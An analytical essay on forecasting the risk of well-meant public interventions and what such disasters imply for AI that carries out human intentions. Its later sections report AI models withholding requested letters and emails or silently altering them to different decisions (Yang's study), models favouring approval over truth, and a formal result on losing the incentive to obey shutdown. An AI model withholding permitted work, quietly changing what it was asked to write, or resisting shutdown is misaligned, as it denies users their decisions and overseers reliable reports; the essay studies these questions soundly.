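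The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first practical use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. But in a class of 46 completed rail projects, a fifth had overrun their budgets by more than 57 per cent. The promoter therefore needed a budget of about £400 million to have a four-in-five chance of staying within it.

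Flyvbjerg also retells a story from Kahneman that shows why the reference class must include every outcome. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall similar teams. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. If the expert had thought only of curricula in use, the forecast would have left out the teams that gave up.

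*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method. Most of the comparisons it describes favour the method over conventional estimates, including one based on 420 building projects in Turkey. However, a study of Icelandic roads and other transport projects found little to gain because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Critics complain that the method corrects a forecast without explaining why projects overrun. A list of disasters, by contrast, can explain failures in detail but does not show how common they are.

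To estimate how often well-intentioned interventions end in catastrophe, a forecaster has to choose which interventions to include before knowing how they turned out, and then count the successes as well as the failures.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Suppose governments carry out 10,000 large interventions and 100 end in disaster. A historian studies all 100 and finds that 80 of them were rushed. To judge how dangerous haste is, the historian also needs to know how many of the other 9,900 were rushed. The table gives three invented possibilities.

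| Rushed interventions | Disasters among them | Unhurried interventions | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 6,000 | 20 (0.3%) |
| 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 2,000 | 20 (1%) |
| 9,500 | 80 (0.8%) | 500 | 20 (4%) |

The historian's 100 case studies would be the same in all three rows, even though haste has a different effect in each. In the top row, haste makes disaster six times as likely, although 98 per cent of rushed interventions still avoid it. In the middle row, haste makes no difference, and in the bottom row, unhurried interventions are more likely to end in disaster.

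David Henderson's essay for the Hoover Institution describes six policies with bad side effects and calls them a tiny fraction of the cases that exist. That may well be true, but the essay does not count the policies that worked, so it cannot show whether such side effects are typical. One of the six is the American fuel-economy law of 1975, which led manufacturers to build lighter cars. Two economists estimated that this would cause between 2,200 and 3,900 extra deaths over ten years among people in cars of the 1989 model year. The estimate is a good reason to look harder at that law, but it is little evidence about other laws.

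A vivid case can also outweigh statistics that people already have. Collins's *The outside view* describes an experiment in which people read how often a treatment worked and then a story about one patient. Only 39 per cent chose a treatment that worked 90 per cent of the time when the story described a bad outcome, while 78 per cent chose one that worked 30 per cent of the time when the story described a good outcome.

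### Which of the cases were well-intentioned

"Well-intentioned" is a poor criterion for selecting cases. Politicians defend nearly every public programme as beneficial, so a loose reading would include street lighting and school meals as well as the Great Leap Forward. A strict reading requires a judgement about motives, which people tend to make after they know the result. If the Aral Sea's fisheries had survived, few people would ask whether the planners had meant well.

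Suppose a case counts only if its leaders mainly wanted to help the public, had no strong private reason to ignore bad news, and did not knowingly accept the harm. Tubewells, oxygen for premature babies and front sleeping clearly qualify. The cane toads, close planting and the sparrow campaign also qualify, though Mao had heard a biologist's warning about the sparrows. Leaded gasoline is doubtful because its makers' motives are disputed. The Aral Sea does not qualify because the planners had decided to sacrifice it. Grain collection probably doesn't either, at least after July 1959, when China's leaders punished the minister who had warned them.

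Dropping those three cases changes the lesson. More obedience would probably have made the harm at least slightly worse in five of the nine cases, but in only two of the remaining six, both from the Great Leap. Dropping them also excludes the county studies of obedient and less obedient officials, which are the best evidence on the subject, because they concern grain collection. In all six remaining cases, people adopted a practice widely before anyone had fairly tested it for the harm it went on to do. The strict cases are therefore mainly a reason to worry about missing tests, and the other three add reasons to want officials who can refuse an order and regulators who can overrule a company.

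There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be. The killing of sparrows, the close planting and the grain quotas all come from one campaign under one leader, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about governments than to three.

### How often new treatments win

Medicine has a much better class of cases, because researchers register many trials before they know the results. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined four sets of publicly funded trials, with a total of 743 trials and 297,744 patients. Each set included every trial that its funder or research group had started, published or not, which matters because researchers are more likely to publish successes.

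Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the old ones, but few did much better. On average, the death rate was about 5 per cent lower among patients on the new treatment. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

In the invented example of a new treatment for babies, a trial was worth running unless doctors were at least 86 per cent sure that the treatment worked. The success rate in the 743 trials was little more than one in two, far below that threshold. Doctors who feel sure that an untested treatment works should therefore ask what they know that the designers of those trials did not.

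The figure doesn't carry over directly to the disasters. The trials made up less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials, and most of them tested cancer treatments. Researchers are also supposed to run a trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better, which by itself pushes the success rate towards half. The sample therefore leaves out treatments that looked too obviously good to test, as extra oxygen did in 1942. A new drug doing slightly worse than the old one is also far less serious than a catastrophe.

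Counts of biological-control releases also include the successes, though they are weaker on harm because few people looked for it.

### The 88 false alarms

People who favour caution face the opposite question of how often regulators act against a danger that turns out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for supposed examples. They found 88, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation, according to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real.

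Four cases passed:

- the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- a warning label on the sweetener saccharin
- limits on treating food with radiation
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a fungus returned.

About a third of the 88 were real dangers. A government assessment found, for example, that acid rain had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States, after critics had dismissed the danger. Another third were still undecided. The rest included scares on which no regulator had acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

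Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, and had sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If every case in the undecided third proved harmless and met their other conditions, genuine false alarms would rise from 5 per cent of the total to more than a third.

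Even a perfect sorting of the 88 would not support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They started from a list of complaints, so their result is the share of complaints that held up, but a regulator needs the share of precautionary rules that proved unnecessary. To find that, someone would have to list every such rule adopted in, say, the 1970s and check each against later research. The missed dangers they use for comparison were also selected by outcome, since most come from collections of cases in which governments had ignored warnings that proved right.

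### Smallpox

A fair sample of large, fast campaigns must include the eradication of smallpox. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified programme, the disease infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977, less than eleven years later. WHO set the goal and coordinated the work across dozens of countries.

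The smallpox campaign was fast, but it relied on a vaccine that doctors had used in various forms since the 1790s. They knew its dangers, which included one or two deaths for every million people vaccinated for the first time, and any other harm had had well over a century to appear. Smallpox was also an unusually good target because it infected only humans, most patients had an unmistakable rash, and one vaccination protected a person for years.

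The organisers also changed the plan when the evidence changed. They had meant to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team short of vaccine instead looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient, and transmission soon stopped. WHO gradually made this the main strategy. WHO also tested batches of vaccine, found that many were too weak, and helped countries make better vaccine. A new forked needle used only about a quarter as much vaccine per person.

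The organisers judged the campaign by the number of smallpox cases, which was harder to fake than the number of vaccinations, but local officials still hid outbreaks for fear of blame. In the autumn of 1973, workers who searched villages in two Indian states found about 10,000 cases, most of which routine reports had missed. The managers responded with more searches, and later offered cash rewards to anyone who reported a case. People fell ill within about two weeks of infection, so a team soon knew if it had failed to contain an outbreak. In parts of South Asia, teams also broke into homes and vaccinated people by force.

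The smallpox campaign shows that speed and central direction can accompany great success, but not that they usually do. In 1955 WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria, using a standard plan that relied largely on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The spraying saved many lives, but mosquitoes became resistant and money ran short, and in 1969 WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in the near term.

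The swine flu campaign of 1976 was faster than either. Twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey had fallen ill, and one had died, from a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. Workers vaccinated about 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and a few died. Officials noticed the pattern and suspended the programme about ten weeks after it began. The decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable given what scientists knew in the spring, and quick detection kept the harm small.

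### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman thought people claim far too often that reforms backfire. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, identified three standard arguments against reform. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect, *futility* that it will change nothing, and *jeopardy* that it will endanger an earlier achievement. Hirschman traced the perversity argument from opponents of the French Revolution, through critics of votes for the poor, to critics of the modern welfare state. An English writer complained in 1833 that laws to relieve distress had created it, and the American author Charles Murray said much the same about welfare in 1984.

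An argument isn't false just because people have repeated it for two centuries. Hirschman's better point is that a perverse result is only one of many possible side effects, and an extreme one. Some side effects are welcome, and some policies have hardly any. People don't gouge out an eye to qualify for a disability benefit, for example. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Drivers who wear seat belts may become a little more careless, but this is unlikely to cause more deaths than the belts prevent.

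Hirschman had also seen a reform get a worse reputation than it deserved. Most Colombian accounts of a 1936 land law said it had backfired completely, because landowners evicted the tenants it was meant to help. When Hirschman studied the record, he found that the law had done a fair amount of good.

By Hirschman's definition, only three of the nine disasters were perverse. Killing sparrows and planting crops too densely reduced the harvest, and advice meant to stop babies choking led to more deaths. The toads were closer to futile. Leaded gasoline did stop engine knock, the canals did water cotton, and the tubewells probably prevented more deaths than they caused. Most of the nine interventions did terrible damage without defeating their own purpose, so "good intentions backfire" describes them poorly, even though they seem to be its best examples.

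Hirschman's reason for expecting perverse effects to be uncommon fits the disasters badly. He thought governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps and learn from each one, which is a reasonable description of a welfare benefit that a parliament revises every few years. But arsenic takes about ten years to mark the skin, the toads could not be removed once released, and Chinese officials reported record harvests while people starved.

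### When one disaster outweighs a thousand successes

One failure can outweigh many successes, so Hirschman could be right that backfiring is rare and still be wrong to find this reassuring. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 campaigns each save 10,000 lives, and the other kills 30 million people, a common estimate for China's famine. The successes save 9.99 million lives, so the thousand campaigns together cause a net loss of about 20 million lives, or about 20,000 per campaign.

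The result depends heavily on how rare the disaster is. If it happens once in 10,000 campaigns, the average campaign saves about 7,000 lives, and the break-even rate is roughly one in 3,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below break-even, a forecaster would need a record of about 9,000 similar campaigns without a disaster. No such record exists, and Flyvbjerg admits that a reference class may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

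Extreme gains can dominate an average just as easily. If smallpox had gone on killing a million people a year, half its toll in 1967, it would have killed nearly 50 million by now. Adding the eradication campaign to the other thousand turns a loss of 20 million lives into a gain of nearly 30 million. Whether the average is positive or negative then depends almost entirely on two of the 1,001 campaigns.

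It is easier to limit the size of the worst failure than to measure how often it happens. Suppose governments tested every campaign in one province before extending it, so that no failure could kill more than 300,000 people. Even if one campaign in 100 then failed that badly, 1,000 campaigns would save 9.9 million lives and kill 3 million people. The result would be much better than before, despite ten times as many disasters. The calculation leaves out the lives lost while other provinces wait for a campaign that works. It also holds only if the harm shows during the trial and stays inside the province.

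### What the cases can support

These nine disasters do not show how likely an intervention is to end in catastrophe, because the total number of interventions is unknown. Adding more disasters to the list would not solve this problem.

A planner can check a new proposal against the ways these interventions failed. The cases also provide some evidence on what makes a failure worse.

The studies of the Chinese famine include counties where few people died, so researchers could estimate how much more dangerous it was to have an outsider in charge. But those estimates apply only to places already undergoing the Great Leap Forward, so they can't be used to work out how likely a government is to start such a campaign.

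Building a proper reference class would be slow. A researcher could list every national health or farming campaign launched between 1950 and 1980, then find out what became of each. The campaigns would have to be that old because hidden harm takes a long time to appear. For example, a study done in 1980 would have counted Bangladesh's tubewells as a success.

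## What the cases show about AI that carries out human intentions

Critics of obedient AI would expect more harm if General Motors, the Soviet planners and Mao had relied on AI systems that tried to do what they wanted, because the systems would not have stalled, refused or done half the job. Defenders of intent alignment would expect less harm, because the systems would have warned the people they worked for, reported results truthfully and looked for side effects.

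### The two arguments

The critics start from the fact that leaders need other people to carry out their plans, and some of those people will not cooperate. Anthropic used this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along with them, so Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. People can also limit a well-meant plan by not cooperating, as Tanzanian peasants did when they fled resettlement.

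The Brookings commentary warns of AI "doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". Most of its examples are machines that follow the wording of a goal but miss its purpose, such as an AI told to eliminate poverty that eliminates the poor. Intent alignment would prevent that mistake, because nobody who asks for an end to poverty wants the poor eliminated.

A person who sincerely wants something harmful is a harder case. Mao wanted the sparrows dead only because he wanted more grain. An AI that served his wish for dead sparrows would have killed them faster, while one that served his wish for grain would have told him that sparrows also eat insects that damage crops. Christiano acknowledges in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that the meaning of "what H wants", where H is the person in charge, is even less clear than what it means for an AI to be "trying".

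Some alignment researchers fear that AI could serve people faithfully and still damage their judgement. It might give them power or new options faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or, while trying to help, produce persuasive but wrong arguments. China's leaders had a similar problem in 1958, when reports of enormous harvests led them to plan for a surplus that did not exist.

Defenders of intent alignment expect an intent-aligned AI to act like a good adviser and tell its principal that a plan is failing if the principal would want to know. OpenAI makes a similar point in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It argues that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails in situations people did not fully anticipate, which is where they most need its help (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model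 Spec*, 2026).

Defenders also expect a well-motivated AI to avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it understands what people value. Critics reply that it could not recognise which actions are drastic without already knowing what people value. An AI that had learned its values from the scientists who released the thistle-eating weevil in North America would probably have judged the risk to native thistles to be minor.

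### What an honest AI could have changed

Grain collection is the best case for defenders of such AI. AI agents that reported the real harvests of 1958 would have removed the false surplus from the records before anyone tried to collect it. They would have been less useful after July 1959, when leaders who heard of a shortage suspected peasants of hiding grain. Those leaders could also have suspected that the AI was faulty.

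An honest AI might also have helped where nobody had measured the harm. In 1972 it could have suggested testing new wells in Bangladesh for every poison the World Health Organization already limited, even though it could not have known about the arsenic underground. In 1942 it could have pointed out that the studies of oxygen for premature babies had measured breathing and blood oxygen but had not followed the babies to see whether they did better. UNICEF and the doctors had little reason to reject such advice, since they wanted the children to be healthy.

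The cases support the defenders much less where leaders had already heard the warning. An AI could have told Mao about insects, as Zhu Xi did, or told General Motors that lead was poisonous, as several scientists did. Soviet planners had forecast the loss of the Aral Sea. In the leaded gasoline case, the principal was also a company with its own interests, and an assistant that did what the Ethyl company wanted might have helped it negotiate its veto over the government's research.

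Whether better warnings make up for extra speed depends on how often leaders listen. Suppose the harm takes a fixed time to appear, and AI agents carry out plans twice as fast as people but always warn about the bad ones. The total harm is the same as with people if leaders drop half of the plans they are warned about. If the agents are ten times as fast, leaders have to drop nine in ten. If honest reports also halve the time it takes to discover the harm, they have to drop eight in ten.

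These disasters cannot show how often leaders heed warnings, because a heeded warning usually prevents the disaster. For example, the United States has no thalidomide catastrophe to study because Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug.

### When a robot should disobey

An agent that thinks its principal has made a mistake must decide whether to obey anyway. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this decision mathematically. In the model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot does not know what the person wants but can infer this from past orders, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

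The chance that the person gives a particular order is proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the value of the ordered action to the person and β measures how prone they are to error. Suppose the robot's owner orders coffee or tea every morning, and the drink the owner wants is worth 1 and the other 0. If β is about 0.72, the owner orders the right drink 80 per cent of the time.

A robot that always obeys therefore serves the right drink on 80 per cent of mornings, while one that serves whichever drink the owner has ordered more often is right about 90 per cent of the time by the third morning. After a few months, the record of orders shows almost certainly that the owner prefers coffee, so the second robot brings coffee every day and is nearly always right, although it disobeys one order in five.

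Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer the robot takes to learn what the person wants.

The proof assumes the robot has an accurate model of the person. Suppose the owner wants tea when they have a sore throat, which happens on 30 per cent of mornings, and the robot's model leaves out sore throats. The owner now orders coffee 62 per cent of the time. The robot concludes that the owner prefers coffee and treats every order for tea as a mistake, so it always serves coffee. That is the right drink on only 70 per cent of mornings, while an obedient robot would still serve the right drink on 80 per cent.

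Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the person. Robots that ignored some of those features could do worse than obedient ones. Robots that also considered irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones, and they obeyed more often while they were learning. The researchers therefore recommended giving a robot too many features rather than too few, and making it lean towards obedience for now.

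They also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys the first ten orders, and after each one it calculates which action it would have chosen if that order were its only evidence. With a good model, it should nearly always choose what the person ordered. If it often chooses something else, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. Ryan Carey later used the same kind of formal model to show that a programming error could remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

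The owner knows about the sore throat, so the robot can learn something from an order for tea. The mistakes in the historical cases were different. Nobody could have learned anything about insects from Mao's order to kill sparrows. A robot that correctly inferred that he wanted grain, but knew no more about birds than he did, would have killed the sparrows too.

The model also assumes that people's mistakes are random, so that they average out over many orders. If somebody orders coffee every day because they wrongly believe it cures their headaches, the robot will conclude that they love coffee. Soviet planners demanded more cotton year after year, and a robot learning from their orders would have become more confident each year that the orders were right. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes are not random, and point to other work that models people with false beliefs.

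### What models do when a user changes course

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested how AI models respond when a user gives an instruction that contradicts their earlier conversation. A model talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months before. The executive insisted in some conversations that the removal had been right, and in others doubted it or came to regret it. The executive then asked for a letter that reversed course, either offering Alex the job back or announcing an outside search for a replacement. Yang ran this test 45 times on each of six models.

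In another test, a founder discussed taking a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Yang ran this test 15 times on each model.

| Model | Letters about Alex written, out of 45 | Of these, letters with unrequested changes | Board email: as asked / different decision / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
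| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The earlier conversation caused the resistance. When Yang asked five of the models for the same letters about Alex without any conversation first, they wrote all 130. Claude usually held back the letter until the executive explained the change of mind. Kimi wrote the letter in most cases and refused outright in 17 of the 19 where it didn't. Most changes to the letters about Alex were apologies or softer wording. In the board emails, the models often replaced the founder's decision to stay private with a plan to pause and try again later.

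When the executive asked whether there was anything else to hear before acting, the models gave an opinion based on the conversation in 268 of 270 cases. Even GPT-5.5, which wrote every letter, gave its view every time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants candid AI, because a leader who wants a warning may get one just by asking.

Yang then tested responses to such behaviour in 360 people, using an assistant with prewritten replies. Participants first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting an imaginary investment, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant simply wrote the cancellation letter, 88 per cent of participants (53 of 60) sent it. When the assistant openly questioned the decision or first asked permission to comment, between 47 and 61 per cent sent it.

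Another 60 people received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, with the change unmarked. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than one that followed instructions. Some may have noticed the change and accepted it, since Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter.

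The study suggests a problem for the idea of AI as a safeguard. Claude resisted bringing Alex back after the executive had defended the removal, and resisted ruling out Alex's return after the executive had come to regret the removal. In both cases, Claude was defending the executive's previous view. The study does not show whether AI can recognise a bad order, because neither decision about Alex was clearly wrong and the executive gave no reason for the reversal. A reason might have satisfied some of the models.

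An AI that had spent two years helping Mao plan the sparrow campaign might therefore have argued against the March 1960 order to stop it. Obedience does the most good at that point, when a leader has recognised a mistake.

### How AI agents differ from officials

A Chinese county official who reported a bad harvest risked a labour camp. AI models face no such threat, but they may still be dishonest. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Brookings warns that a model can learn to favour approval over truth. Yang cites studies in which models repeated the answers users preferred, and did so more when they had stored information about the user. Training rewards could therefore affect a model much as the hope of promotion affected officials.

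One model can do the work of many officials. Suppose the officials running 1,500 counties receive a harmful order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing it. On average, 75 counties are spared, and comparing their harvests with the others' shows what the order did. If copies of one model run every county and all make the same choice, there is a 95 per cent chance that none refuses. The average number of refusals is still 75, but either every county follows the order or none does, so the country cannot make that comparison.

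Real models are less uniform than that. Kimi wrote the requested letter in 8 of 15 runs after conversations in which the executive had consistently defended the removal, and the models differed greatly. A government that used several companies' models would keep some variety in how they responded. But some of Kimi's variation was chance, whereas native officials in China adjusted their grain collection to the local harvest. Random refusals would give researchers a comparison, but they would not protect the places that most needed protection.

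AI agents can write orders and reports much faster than office staff can. Whether they would speed up a physical intervention depends on the machines available. An AI could have planned the Karakum Canal quickly, but workers would still have had to dig its 1,300 kilometres. AI would make more difference to medical advice, which needs no construction. Parents in Avon followed such advice within a few years.

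### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

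OpenAI wants its models to warn people without overruling them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. Models must also accept correction and shutdown, and tell people when they disagree with a decision.

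Under these rules, a model could have told Mao that sparrows also eat insects and then helped kill them, unless it judged that the campaign crossed one of OpenAI's firm safety limits.

OpenAI's Spec used to tell models to control and communicate side effects in a rule at its highest level, which users cannot override. OpenAI has moved the rule to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he cites a response from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A rule that users can switch off protects users who overlook a side effect better than it protects the public from users who have decided to accept one, as the Soviet planners had.

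The Spec also has a new section on how models should use past conversations. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling them to consider a user's history without letting it override the details of a request. Letting history override those details is the fault Yang found. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in a hard case.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution relies less on rules and more on character. Under it, Claude can refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, like a conscientious objector, but should prefer raising concerns or declining to drastic action. Claude should also raise doubts before starting a task where possible, since stopping halfway can do more damage than finishing or never beginning. Likewise, a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop partway through.

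### The case against letting AI overrule people

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own judgement. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. Anthropic gives more practical reasons for caution. A model may know little about the situation, be unable to check what it has been told, or be the target of deliberate deception, and it can repeat the same mistake in many conversations.

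The history of infant care shows how that could go wrong. An AI trained on the medical writing of 1950 would have learned that premature babies needed extra oxygen. In Arnall Patz's trial, a few night nurses secretly turned the oxygen on. An AI that ran the incubators and could overrule Patz could have done so for every baby, leaving no group on less oxygen for comparison. A few years later, it would have learned from Dr Spock to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

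The flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner acted against the pilots on two flights, and more than 300 people died. *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026) describes how the software pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the plane was tilted too far up. On both flights the sensor data was wrong, and the pilots had not been trained to stop the software. Every plane of that type carried the same software and so had the same weakness. The essay calls the software "aligned" because it did what its designers intended. That stretches the word, since it was a simple control program that did not represent what anyone wanted.

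Overruling people could still save lives on balance if the AI were accurate enough. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large plans would end in disaster, and that an AI blocks 90 of them but also blocks 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 sound plans. About 85 per cent of the blocked plans are then sound, so blocking them all is worthwhile only if a disaster does at least five and a half times as much harm as a sound plan does good. The Great Leap Forward would easily meet that threshold, but nobody knows the real error rates, and an AI that relied on the same mistaken assumptions as the experts would miss many more of the disasters.

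People could get much of the benefit and still make the decision themselves. If they tested the 585 suspect plans on a small scale first, they could stop most of the bad ones and let most of the sound ones proceed, provided that the harm showed up in the test. This requires the AI to object openly. A user can argue with an AI that refuses a task, ask somebody else or reconsider, but may never find out that the AI disagreed if it quietly changes a letter, as several of Yang's models did.
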